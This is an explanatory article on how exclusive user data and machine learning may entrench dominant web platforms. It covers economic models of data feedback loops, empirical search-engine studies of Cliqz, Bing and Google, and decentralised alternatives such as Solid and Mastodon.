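# Concentration of data and utility in web platforms, and the case for decentralised alternatives

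## What is the argument about data and utility on the web?

A small number of companies run the services through which most people search, shop, post and talk online. These companies record what their users do and use the records to train machine learning systems, which rank search results, recommend videos, choose adverts and, more recently, hold conversations. Critics argue that the records give the companies an advantage no newcomer can match, that the companies keep most of the data's value, and that the economy and society are worse off as a result. Many of these critics think the solution is services that no single company owns, while some want a legal remedy instead. Other people think the large services are large because they are good, and that users get much of the benefit.

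### Platforms, training and utility

A platform is an online service that one firm runs and many people use to search, post, trade or talk. Google Search, Amazon and Facebook are platforms, but a personal blog is not. User data is what people leave behind when they use a service, such as clicks, queries, posts, messages, purchases and conversations with chatbots. People hand over some of it knowingly, as when they write a post, but they never think about much of it, such as how long they watched a video before scrolling on.

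Training lets engineers get a program to do something without writing out the rules. Rieder, Sileno and Gordon, in *Concentrated power and economic embeddings in ML & AI*, use the example of a spam filter. People label a pile of emails as spam or not spam. The program, which contains many adjustable numbers, guesses a label for each email, and after a wrong guess the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to improve the guess. After enough emails, the filter also does well on mail that nobody has labelled. On a platform, users supply labels through their ordinary activity. When someone searches for a cheap flight, skips two results and clicks the third, the click serves as a noisy label, suggesting that the third result suited the query better than the two above it.

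In this debate, "utility" can mean how useful a service is to its users or how much profit it brings its owner. The two often rise together, since a better search engine draws more searches and so sells more adverts. But a results page that puts four adverts above the best answer can earn more while being less useful, and an encyclopedia written by volunteers can help a great many people and earn nothing. Economists often use the word more broadly. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) uses it to mean a system's overall benefit to society, including both users and owners. Platforms do concentrate profit in a few firms, but their usefulness is spread over billions of people, so the complaint about usefulness has to be that users get less than they could have had.

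### Centralised, federated and peer-to-peer

Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, published in the same series as internet engineers' standards, defines centralisation as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function of the internet. Rent here means income from holding a position others cannot bypass. The definition concerns who has control rather than how the computers are arranged. A big platform runs on many thousands of computers across several continents, which an engineer could fairly call distributed, but one firm decides what all of them do.

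In a federated network, many separate operators run their own servers, and a shared protocol (a public set of rules for exchanging messages) lets users on different servers reach each other. Email works this way, so someone with a university account can write to someone with a Gmail account even though neither operator controls the other. Mastodon, a social network for short posts, applies the same idea to public conversation.

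Peer-to-peer systems go further by removing the division between servers and users. Camarillo (2009), in *Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Architecture*, calls a system peer-to-peer if its members share their own resources to provide the service, so that each member both requests services from the others and provides services to them. His clearest example is the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, which cuts a file into pieces. Everyone who is still downloading also uploads the pieces they already have, so no central machine has to send the whole file to everybody. Some peer-to-peer systems are partly centralised. Napster, an early music-sharing service, kept a central index of who had which song, while the songs travelled between users' computers.

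A blockchain is a set of records that many parties keep jointly. NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a primer from the US standards agency, describes blockchains as digital ledgers that resist tampering and reveal it, with no central repository and usually no central authority such as a bank, company or government. The participating computers add entries in batches called blocks and follow a common procedure to agree on which block comes next. A token is a tradable unit recorded on such a ledger, and Bitcoin is the best-known example. Later projects have used tokens to pay people who contribute storage or computing, or to give holders a vote.

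### From independent sites to a few services

Tim Berners-Lee invented the web in 1989 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Berners-Lee (2025), in *Why I gave the world wide web away for free*, recalls persuading his managers in 1993 to put the web in the public domain, because he could not ask everyone to use it and also pay for each search or upload. Anyone could then set up a site and link to any other without asking permission. Berners-Lee (2024), in *Marking the Web's 35th Birthday*, remembers the web's first decade as decentralised, with a long tail of small sites and local communities.

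The argument may be partly nostalgic. *Way back then* (Agarwal and Sastry, 2022) traces the 100 most popular websites over more than 25 years, using copies stored by the Internet Archive. The web already had giants in the 1990s, including Yahoo and the home-page host Geocities, and Google, Facebook and TikTok later replaced them at the top. Over the period, news and education sites lost ground to streaming and social networking sites.

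Dixon (2018), in *Why decentralization matters*, dates the shift from open protocols to company platforms to the mid-2000s. Until then, most internet services rested on open protocols, and businesses that built on them could trust that the rules would stay the same. Then Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon built services that did more than the open protocols could, and smartphones sped up the change by moving people from the web into apps. Dixon criticises the platforms but says users moved because the new services were more sophisticated and many were free. Nottingham adds that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join it (the network effect), and that large sites made leaving harder by securing legal bans on outside services that tried to connect to theirs.

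How far has concentration gone? McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity*, counted the outbound links in about 6 billion Reddit comments and 11.8 billion tweets, taking links as a stand-in for attention. On Reddit the ten most-linked domains drew around 35% of all links in 2006 and about 60% in 2019. On Twitter the top ten went from about 50% in 2011 to more than 70% in 2019, with a dip around 2014. They also computed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

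HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²,

where each s is one domain's share of the links. The index is close to 0 when many domains have small, even shares and equals 1 when one domain has everything, and it rose on both networks. Meanwhile the number of different domains that Twitter users linked to in a month grew from 246,000 to 447,000. The web was getting larger and more top-heavy at once.

Links that people post on two social networks are a rough measure of attention, and they do not show who holds how much data. McCarthy and colleagues explain the pattern without appealing to user data, pointing instead to network effects, competition across national borders, and the tendency of new links to go to sites that already have many. Concentration of attention is fairly well documented, but the claim that user data causes it needs separate evidence.

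### The search for alternatives

Proposals to remove data from the platforms' control are older than most of the platforms. Narayanan and colleagues trace them to the "infomediaries" of the late 1990s, companies that would hold consumers' data and bargain with marketers on their behalf. Nearly all of the excitement about infomediaries had gone within five years. The idea returned at the end of the 2000s as the personal data store, which a person controls and applications must ask for data. Decentralised social networks developed over the same period, mostly in response to the success of the big commercial ones. Public interest grew after a series of privacy blunders by Facebook and Google that began in 2009, and Diaspora, perhaps the best-known project to result, raised more than $200,000 from the public. Wikipedia listed about 40 decentralised social networks by February 2012, but few people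 used them, which Narayanan and colleagues set out to explain.

Berners-Lee's own project, Solid, takes this approach. It is a protocol for personal data stores, which he calls pods, and each person decides which applications may use the data in their pod. His 2024 letter also praises Mastodon and Bluesky, another social network built on an open protocol, as services that do not feed off their users' engagement.

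A separate movement grew out of blockchains. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, and Ethereum later extended blockchains from payments to general programs that run on a shared ledger. Ethereum's co-founder Gavin Wood used the name "Web 3.0" in 2014 for an online world built on such ledgers, and "Web3" became the usual label for the movement.

### The argument in six steps

Critics seldom lay out their case in order. Put together, their writings make six claims.

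1. Platforms collect user data that others lack.
2. Training on this data improves the platforms' services.
3. The improvement entrenches the platforms, because it draws in users whom rivals then cannot win back.
4. The platforms keep most of the gain, and the people who supplied the data get little of it.
5. Economic and social harm follows.
6. Decentralised designs would prevent this.

In *The web is under threat. Join us and fight for it*, Berners-Lee (2018) covers more of this argument in one page than any other source. He writes that a few dominant platforms lock in their position by buying up challengers and hiring the best people, and that user data gives them a further competitive advantage. He expects the next 20 years to be "far less innovative than the last". He also says concentration has made it possible to weaponise the web at scale, with fake accounts, conspiracy theories and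 interference in elections. In 2018 he asks for regulation and better incentives, and the 2024 letter includes Solid as part of the remedy.

He says little about training, but Rieder and colleagues discuss it. In the data feedback loop, a more accurate service attracts more use, which produces more training examples, which make the service more accurate again. The owner can also spend the proceeds on better staff or on collecting more data, so an early lead may turn into dominance. Privacy International, a campaign group, calls much the same thing a "vicious cycle" and expects AI to make user data even more valuable.

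Dixon is the best source for the fourth claim. He describes a life cycle in which a young platform tries to attract users and outside businesses that build on it, since both make it more valuable. Once growth levels off, the easiest way for the platform to keep earning more is to extract data from the users and compete with the businesses. His examples include Facebook's treatment of the game maker Zynga and Twitter's treatment of the independent apps that people once used to read it.

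Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to AI. Large models need more data and computing power than most organisations have, so a few companies end up controlling them. Without decentralisation, they write, "democratization will be nearly impossible". This is a strong claim, but their review of 71 studies catalogues the components of decentralised AI systems and does not test whether such systems would spread the gains. They also acknowledge that no decentralised AI network has yet been widely adopted.

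The six claims depend on each other less than the numbering suggests, and any one of them could be false without changing the rest much. Even if rivals had comparable data, the platforms might still pull ahead, because training also takes computing power and skilled staff, and they have more of both. If the data was exclusive but training on it improved the service very little, it could still make money through better-targeted adverts, and users could still be stuck because their friends were there. A real improvement in the service need not entrench a platform either. Yahoo had one of the largest audiences of the 1990s, and presumably the records to match, but it lost its place to Google.

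The later claims can also be true or false separately. An entrenched platform might pass most of the gain on to its users as a better free service, and still do harm through what it knows about them or through its power over what they read. It might also keep the gain and do no great harm, since a company's high profits do not by themselves leave anyone worse off. Nottingham warns that market concentration does not always mean a competition problem. Someone who accepts that platforms do harm can still doubt that decentralisation is the remedy. Decentralised services might attract few users, become concentrated again, or lose more in convenience than they gain in fairness. A law could perhaps address the harm with less trouble.

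### Who takes which side

Economists who study data markets work mostly on the first four claims. They ask how much more data improves a product and who gets the money, and some would treat data as a kind of labour and pay for it. Competition authorities need evidence about a particular market that will stand up in court. US authorities have traditionally looked at how far prices exceed costs, but Rieder and colleagues point out that this measure is awkward to apply to a product that is free to its users. Politicians have been less cautious. The same essay quotes EU lawmakers who call the large platforms "gatekeepers" and US lawmakers who accuse them of abusing their dominance. Privacy International sides with the regulators on the remedy. It wants authorities to control mergers more strictly and to count privacy as part of a product's quality, and its programme does not depend on decentralised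 technology.

Advocates of the decentralised web and blockchain developers both oppose the dominant web platforms, but they disagree about what will motivate people to build alternatives. The first group relies on open standards and on people willing to build with them. Chris Dixon thinks goodwill stopped being enough long ago, as very few new protocols have caught on widely since the early 1990s, and that tokens solve the problem by paying people to build and maintain a network. He has a stake in the answer, as he is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, and his own essay carries the firm's notice about its investments in digital assets.

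Others think scale serves users. Nottingham, though not a supporter of the platforms, sets out much of the case for this view: large operators can offer better quality at lower cost, and risky work such as card processing benefits from concentrated expertise. Narayanan and colleagues add that some functions, including search and the detection of fraud and spam, are hard or impossible without a view of everyone's data at once.

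Both sides can cite spam as evidence. Dixon counts email as a success for open protocols because hundreds of companies could work on spam filters without asking permission, whereas only Twitter could work on Twitter's spam after it shut out independent developers. Nottingham points out that the same filters made running a mail server so laborious that people handed the job to a few large providers, which can now cripple a small server by deciding its mail is unwanted.

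## Why might user data entrench the firm that has most of it?

An email provider with a hundred million accounts receives most new kinds of spam before a small provider does. Its filter improves sooner, which gives people a reason to open accounts there, and their mail then improves the filter further. This cycle is called a data feedback loop. Economists and computer scientists have modelled it mathematically but disagree about how often it leaves one firm dominant. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about prices and how readily users abandon a slightly worse service.

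### What each link requires

The loop starts only if using the service produces records that the firm can keep and its rivals cannot get. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) argues that this exclusivity makes the advantage unusually hard to copy. An aircraft maker can catch up with a rival by hiring its best engineers, but a search engine that hires Google's programmers still lacks Google's records. If rivals could buy similar records, or if public sources were just as useful, the loop would break.

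The firm must also learn from the data it collects, because unused records don't improve the service. In the 1990s Yahoo sorted websites by hand. According to Prüfer and Schottmüller, the shift to learning from user data came in 2001, when Google began to use the clicks in its search logs. They credit that step for Google's lead from 2003. This may explain how Yahoo lost despite its huge audience.

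Old data also loses value. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, trained a small language model on 100 megabytes of Reddit text from one date and tested how well it predicted the next word in text from later dates. They then calculated the smaller amount of fresh text that would have predicted equally well. Text about world news lost half its value in about three years and text about politics in about four and a half, while text about history would take more than a century. A big archive therefore gives a firm weak protection against newcomers in a fast-moving subject, but a steady flow of new data matters more there, and the firm with the most users collects the most.

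Next, people have to notice the improvement and act on it. A recommendation system that picks slightly better songs may attract nobody if listeners cannot tell the difference. The new users must also provide information the firm lacks. The millionth person to look up the weather in London gives a search engine almost no new information.

### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two kinds of learning that the loop can involve. Google Maps learns across users, so one driver's journey improves the traffic forecast for everybody. Google's Nest thermostat learns from each user separately, adapting to the temperatures that household likes.

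Learning from data across users creates a barrier to entry. A new map service gives every driver worse traffic forecasts, including people who have never used a map service before. Learning from one user's data instead discourages that user from switching. A household that has had a Nest for three years would have to train a new thermostat from scratch, but a household buying its first thermostat has no such reason to prefer Nest, however many Google has sold.

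The advantages of having more user data differ somewhat from an ordinary network effect. A telephone is useful because of the people on the network now, and becomes useless if they leave, whereas a traffic forecast still benefits in part from data collected from drivers who have since left. Someone joining a telephone network also has to guess which network other people will join, while a driver can use whichever map is better today and switch tomorrow.

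But Hagiu and Wright find that when a service both adapts to each user and improves with everyone's use, people again have to guess which service others will choose. Someone who settles on a search engine of this kind will find it harder to leave later, and so wants to pick the one that others will use and improve. Hagiu and Wright think Google therefore probably benefits from a real network effect in search, even though trying Bing costs nothing. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock people in.

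Their 2020 model also shows how a firm with less data can win. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price, period after period, and each period the whole market goes to whichever offers the better deal. The entrant wins if its product, leaving data aside, is better than the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × (d₀ + δd₁ + δ²d₂ + …).

Here d₀ is how much more the incumbent's data is worth to a customer today than the entrant's. The later terms, d₁, d₂ and so on, give the same difference after one period, two periods and so on, with each firm's data valued as if that firm had served every customer in the meantime. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when firms care more about future profit.

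In a hypothetical market, the incumbent has finished learning, and its data adds 10 to the value of its product. The entrant's data adds nothing today, but after one period of serving the market its data would add 12, because the entrant has a better method. So d₀ is 10 and every later d is −2. If δ is 0.9, Δ is −0.8, and the entrant wins even with a slightly worse product. It sells at a loss at first because later profits more than make up for it. If δ is 0.5, Δ is 4, and the entrant needs a clearly better product to start with.

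This argument relies heavily on selling at a loss, but most web platforms already charge their users nothing. Hagiu and Wright consider what happens under across-user learning when every price is fixed at zero. Customers then compare only what the two products offer today, so the entrant in the invented case would need a product that was better by 10. Their optimism about entrants therefore applies less well to free search than to a thermostat that customers buy. An entrant could pay people to use its service, but that is harder than cutting a price because some people will take the money and click at random.

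The winning firm also earns more from learning across users than from learning within one user. People who foresee that a thermostat will become harder to replace as it learns their habits want a lower price before they commit, whereas a single driver has no reason to bargain over data that will help everyone else. In the model of across-user learning, the winner's customers don't gain from its further learning, because it raises its price to match. They can even lose, because the other firm stops offering discounts as it falls further behind. Hagiu and Wright expect customers to get some of the benefit under more realistic competition.

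### How a market can tip to one firm

Prüfer and Schottmüller reach a gloomier conclusion, starting from different assumptions. Their two firms never change their prices and compete by improving quality. Each firm's revenue is proportional to its number of users, as it roughly is for a service that lives on adverts. The firms take turns to invest, and an improvement of size x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

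where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard innovation is in general, and α measures how much user data helps. A firm with every user pays only the first part. The fewer users a firm has, the more it pays for each improvement.

With α at 0.4, a firm with 90% of users pays an extra 0.04 per unit of improvement for the data it lacks, while its rival, with 10%, pays an extra 0.36. The leader therefore improves more, wins more users and has an even lower cost next time. The gap in quality can still narrow when it is the weaker firm's turn to invest. But Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, while both firms have users, the effect of any addition to a firm's starting lead on that gap grows over time. From almost any starting point, the market therefore eventually tips, meaning that one firm takes all of it, at least in every period when that firm invests.

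Both firms then largely stop innovating. The loser knows that the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, so it gives up, and the leader has little reason to spend money on a service that everyone already uses. The leader keeps collecting data, which now mainly keeps other firms out. When Prüfer and Schottmüller assume that quality decays over time, the leader invests, but only a little.

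Better technology may not be enough for an entrant to restore competition in such a market. Unless its costs of innovation are much lower than the incumbent's, it needs more than half the market straight after its launch, or the loop works against it. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, explain that investors will therefore not back a challenger if they expect the leader to copy its product quickly and cheaply. The leader might instead buy the challenger and combine the better technology with its own data, which would bring that technology into use but leave users with one firm.

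The same effect can extend to other markets. If records from one service make it cheaper to improve another, a firm that dominates the first market has an advantage in the second, even over established companies that never used data this way. Prüfer and Schottmüller call this a domino effect.

The assumption that firms take turns mostly keeps the mathematics manageable, but the result depends on data being exclusive, as the paper says, and on quality having no upper limit. If a search engine's quality had a limit, the leader would run out of improvements to make and the laggard could catch up. The model also makes a firm's costs depend only on its latest share of users, so a small firm cannot build up an archive of data over many years. The cost of each unit of improvement falls in a straight line as that share rises, which is hard to reconcile with how machine learning usually behaves, because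 it means that going from 0% to 10% of users saves a firm as much per unit as going from 90% to 100%.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what happens to innovation. Mayer-Schönberger (2020), in *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, thinks the leading firms will keep innovating and that this is part of the problem. Large firms have long had lower costs per unit and often network effects, but newcomers with good ideas could still displace them, as Facebook did MySpace. He argues that machine learning shifts part of innovation from human ideas to records of behaviour, which the largest firms hold, so innovation no longer offsets their other advantages. He reasons from examples such as Spotify and Siri, without a formal model. He expects the leader to innovate faster than everyone else, whereas Prüfer and Schottmüller expect it to innovate very little, so the two accounts cannot both describe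 the same firm at the same time.

### Diminishing returns cut both ways

Each additional batch of data usually improves a system less than the batch before. A common pattern is a power law, in which error is proportional to the number of records raised to some negative power. If that power is −0.25, halving the error takes 16 times the data. A system that makes errors 10% of the time when trained on 10,000 records would need 160,000 records to reach 5%, and 2.56 million to reach 2.5%.

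Diminishing returns to data slow the leader's improvement, but they do not by themselves help an entrant catch up. If the leader has 160,000 records, another 10,000 would cut its error rate from 5% to about 4.9%. The same addition would cut the error rate of an entrant with 10,000 records from 10% to about 8.4%, an improvement some 21 times as large. But the entrant starts with twice the leader's error rate, and it needs 150,000 more records to draw level.

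Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, is the best-known advocate of the optimistic reading. He argues that diminishing returns weaken the feedback loop, because a firm that already has plenty of data gains little from more. According to Mayer-Schönberger, he also stresses skill, pointing to the choice of machine learning methods as something that sets firms apart. Klein and colleagues explain that if Google leads because its algorithm is better, a rival can write a better one, and regulators have little reason to step in. Google had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make the point about diminishing returns wrong.

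Hagiu and Wright add that a learning curve may be S-shaped, with little benefit until a firm has some minimum amount of data, then rapid gains, then a plateau. Before either firm reaches the steep part, the advantage depends on how much more data each needs to get there, so an entrant whose method works with less data can be ahead of an incumbent that has more. But once the incumbent is on the plateau and the entrant is still on the early flat stretch, the entrant has to get through a period in which its data gives its users almost no benefit.

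### Why a small gap can starve an entrant

Varian's argument concerns a firm that learns on its own and receives data whatever it does. In a market, a firm receives data only if it attracts users. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) makes this point in reply to Varian by name.

Their models use the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to choose between trying them out (exploration) and playing the one that has paid best so far. A company running a search engine faces the same choice when it considers testing a new way to rank results. It may learn something from the test, but some users in the test will get worse results while it runs.

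*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulates two firms learning which of ten options users liked most. Typically, 2,000 users arrived one at a time, and each went to the firm that had better satisfied its last 100 users. Some firms used a "greedy" algorithm, which always offers whatever looks best so far, and others explored. When both firms started together, the greedy algorithm often won, although it does poorly over the long run when a firm has no competitor. In what the paper calls a "death spiral", a firm that explored looked slightly worse for a while, lost users, had fewer people to learn from and fell further behind.

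They then gave one firm a head start and tested its two benefits, the extra data and the established reputation, separately. Either was enough to produce a significant advantage, and even a small lead in data turned into a large gap in market share. But a firm that had some users to itself was also freer to explore, so it tended to choose a better algorithm, and users ended up better off than when both firms started together. This is nearly the opposite of Prüfer and Schottmüller's lazy leader, although they use innovation to mean continued spending on quality, while here it means the initial choice of a better learning method.

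These results depend heavily on how users choose a firm. In the simulations, every user goes to the firm with the higher score, even when the difference is tiny. When Aridor and colleagues had enough users pick a firm at random, the better algorithms won, because a firm that had fallen behind still had users to learn from.

In the power-law example, the leader starts with 160,000 records and the entrant with 10,000, and the market produces 100,000 new records a month. If all of them go to the leader, after a year its error rate is about 2.9% and the entrant's is still 10%. If the entrant keeps a tenth of the market, its error rate falls to about 5.3% and the leader's to 3.0%. The initial gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to a little over 2, although the leader is now more than a million records ahead. So diminishing returns help an entrant catch up, provided it keeps some users while its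 service is worse. Users might stay because they like its privacy policy, because it came with their phone, or because they haven't noticed the difference.

### What sharing the data would change

If exclusive data drives the loop, one apparent remedy is to make firms share it. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing gives both firms the same costs and removes the mechanism that tips the market, without reducing the leader's incentive to innovate. The overall effect on welfare is ambiguous because two firms now pay for research that one might have done, but their calculations suggest that sharing is worthwhile when user data matters a lot.

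Hagiu and Wright find that an entrant expecting to receive the incumbent's records has less reason to attract customers with low prices beforehand. If the entrant has a good product and would otherwise have discounted heavily, customers can lose more from the higher prices than they later gain from the shared data.

In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) ask whether competition makes platforms serve their users as well as they could. In their model, two platforms each choose a learning algorithm, and then each user picks one platform and stays with it. When the platforms keep their data separate, the one with the worse algorithm can keep every user. Suppose a music service with a mediocre algorithm and data from a million listeners picks 8 good songs out of 10. A rival's algorithm would pick 9 with the same data but only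 5 with one person's data. No listener wants to switch alone, even though all would gain by switching together. The quality of service users get can range from the best possible with everyone's data down to the best possible with one person's.

If the platforms shared their data, the rival's algorithm would no longer suffer from its lack of listeners, but free-riding would lead both platforms to explore too little. Exploration benefits everyone, but it means some listeners hear bad songs. Once the data is pooled, each listener would rather use a service that explores little and benefit from experiments on listeners elsewhere. A platform that explored as much as is best for listeners overall would therefore lose users to one that explored less.

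Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one safe option and one risky one. They assume, optimistically, that users look ahead and compare platforms correctly. When users value the future as much as the present, sharing data leads to a result strictly better than the worst outcome with separate data and strictly worse than the best. Whether users gain from sharing therefore depends on which outcome the market would have reached without it. They suggest that the market can reach the worst outcome when one platform opens shortly before the other and collects all the users, and that sharing would help in that case.

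## How large is the advantage where it has been measured?

Few firms will let outsiders delete part of their data to measure how much worse the service gets, but researchers have come close three times in web search. More data clearly improved the results of a tiny German search engine. For Microsoft's Bing, researchers estimated that even Google's data would barely improve the results. At a Chinese company that had recently moved into search, losing the market leader's help did harm at first, but about half of that harm later disappeared. The firms differed greatly in size and the researchers did not all measure the same thing, so these findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

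### A small search engine with less and less data

Cliqz was a search engine and browser from Munich that promised its users privacy. In late April 2020, days before it announced its closure, its engineers ran an experiment for Klein and colleagues. They changed only how much click-and-query data the search algorithm could use, keeping the algorithm itself and the index (the firm's catalogue of web pages) the same.

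These data counted how often people searched for a phrase and then clicked a particular link. Cliqz produced results at 12 levels of data, from 100% down to 10% in steps of 10 percentage points, then at 1% and 0.1%. At each level it multiplied every count by the percentage and rounded down. A count of 10 became 5 at the 50% level, 1 at the 10% level and 0 at the 1% level, where the algorithm no longer had any sign that people had chosen that link. The algorithm could still use clicks from similar phrases, so a search for "Lady Gaga best hits" benefited from the clicks of people who had typed "Lady Gaga hits".

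The test queries came from one week of searches by people who used Cliqz's browser or its Firefox extension. The software recorded their searches on any search engine, including Google. Cliqz could therefore collect some of the data that Google would otherwise have held exclusively, but only from people who had installed its software.

Cliqz sorted the distinct queries by how often people made them, split them into five groups and drew 1,000 queries from each. Klein and colleagues then fetched Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. For 493 of them, two research assistants and 563 online workers rated the top five results on a scale from 1 to 7, with about four people judging each results page. They did not know which search engine had produced the page or how much data it had used. They rated Cliqz's results at five of the 12 data levels. Where Cliqz returned nothing, the researchers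 entered the lowest rating.

| Group of queries | Share of distinct queries | Average searches a week | Share of traffic | Cliqz's rating | Bing's rating | Google's rating | Cliqz's gain from 50% to 100% of its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 0.00 |
| Popular | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 | 0.03 |
| Less popular | 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 | 0.05 |
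| Rare | 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 | 0.13 |
| Rarest | 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 | 0.31 |

Quality levelled off at about 20% of Cliqz's data for the three more popular groups of queries, but was still rising at 100% for the two rare groups, which made up 74% of the traffic. The last column shows how much Cliqz gained from the final doubling of its data, which was nothing for the most popular queries and about a third of a point for the rarest. These estimates come from a regression that allows for some raters being more generous and some queries being harder.

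The boundary is a little less sharp than "flat at 20%", because in the same regression the rating for the less popular group rose by 0.33 between 20% and 100% of the data, almost as much as the 0.35 for rare queries. But nearly all of the less popular group's rise came before 50%, while the rarest queries were still improving substantially after that.

Cliqz's rating was within about 0.2 points of Google's on the three groups of popular queries, so its algorithm was good enough when it had click data. On the rarest queries, it was one point behind. Google's rating also fell from popular to rare queries, but by much less.

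Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. A firm that really had a tenth of the data would also have trained its algorithm on that tenth, which would probably have made it worse. Its click counts would also have been noisier, because a small sample can put the wrong link on top by chance, whereas scaling every count down keeps the proportions about right.

For rare queries, the rounding probably has the opposite effect and may account for some of the steep decline. A link that one person clicked has a count of 1, which is rounded down to 0 at every level below 100%. If Cliqz had instead deleted half of its clicks at random, about half of those single clicks would have remained.

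Empty result pages also affect the measured gap. Cliqz returned nothing for 3% of the rated queries when it used all its data, and for half of them when it used 1%. In their article's supplement, Klein and colleagues repeat the analysis using only queries that got results at every data level. Cliqz's gap to Google on the rarest queries shrinks from 1.00 to 0.49, and the curves flatten at the upper end. They think the remaining queries are simply easier, which seems right, and a user who gets an empty page has received worse service.

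The experiment could only remove data, so it cannot show how much Cliqz would have improved with Google's click-and-query data. Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz would ever have matched Google on rare queries.

### What happens when Google users try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested how people in the US choose between Google and Bing on desktop computers. In spring 2024 they recruited people from Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. After consistency checks and dropouts, 1,461 were in the final analysis, and about 96% of these mainly used Google.

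The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

- The control group only read instructions for changing browser bookmarks.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days. After that nobody reminded them to switch back.
- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default again, with no money attached.

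Making people choose a search engine raised Bing's share of searches only slightly, from 0.7% to 1.9% in the active choice group. Paying people to try Bing had a much larger effect, which partly lasted. Among those who switched for the bonus, 33% stayed with Bing when they had to choose again. Of the stayers who answered an exit survey, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected. By the end of the study, about two months after the first survey, Bing had 22% of searches in the switch bonus group, including people who had turned the money down, compared with 2.5% in the active choice group.

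Bing kept an even larger share of users in the default change group, about 40% after four weeks. When the researchers asked people in this group why they still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

For half of the Google users who were offered $10 for two weeks, the extension also secretly made Bing worse by reversing the order of the ordinary results on every page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, from about 24% of searches, and these users rated Bing's links as less relevant than users who saw the normal order did. The ratings suggest that many Google users had expected Bing to be almost this bad before they tried it. Yet the reversal lowered Bing's later share by only 3.4 percentage points, which can't be distinguished from chance in this sample, though the data are also consistent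 with a loss of up to 9 points.

If people barely react when search results are shown in reverse order, they are unlikely to react to the smaller improvement that more user data would bring. Allcott and colleagues cite similar evidence from Google's US antitrust trial, where the company's internal experiments suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

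To separate the reasons for Google's lead, they fitted a model to the experiment. Among users of the Chrome browser, where Google is the default, Bing's share is

(1 − φ) × S(q − c).

Here φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, q is how much better people think Bing is than Google (negative on average), and c is the cost of switching. Because tastes differ, S gives the fraction of people who would pick Bing at a given q − c. The estimates are 34% for φ and less than one cent per two weeks for c. The median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. A great many people are close to indifferent, so even this 21-cent drop changes which search engine many of them choose.

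In the model, 18% of Chrome users would choose Bing if they all knew its true quality and paid attention. If they all knew its quality but 34% still never reconsidered their choice, Bing would get 66% of that 18%, or about 12%. Its actual share on Chrome is 1.3%. Across the US desktop market, removing these frictions would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, even though some users of Microsoft's own browser would switch to Google. Users would gain about $6 each per year. Google would still have three quarters of the market, because most people prefer it.

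The model also gives rough estimates of how different defaults would change Google's market share. A screen that makes Chrome users choose a search engine would reduce it by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would reduce it by 39 points, but the average user would lose the equivalent of $73 a year, since many people who strongly prefer Google would never get around to switching back. If Bing were the default for two weeks and people then had to choose, Google would lose 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

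### How much Google's data would help Bing

Allcott and colleagues also used Bing's internal search logs. They took 43,991 queries that had not appeared on Bing for a year and followed them over the next year as searches came in. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

The researchers compared each query with itself as it accumulated searches. Comparing popular queries with rare ones would have been misleading, because popular queries are often easy. Anyone who types "facebook.com" wants Facebook. Clicking can also change because searchers want different things over time. When a news story breaks, early searchers may click through to read it, while later ones may only want to check a date and not click at all. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicking that came from Bing putting a different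 link on top. They reasoned that any benefit to Bing from more searches had to come through the links it showed and their order.

They fitted a curve of the form

r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where r is the click-through rate and n is the number of past searches for the query. At θ = 0 the curve is a straight line, and as θ approaches 1 it becomes a logarithm. Their estimate of θ was about 0.95, with β at 0.0056. On this curve, going from 10 searches to 100 adds about 1.6 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2. Each step brings a similar improvement but takes ten times as many searches as the one before it.

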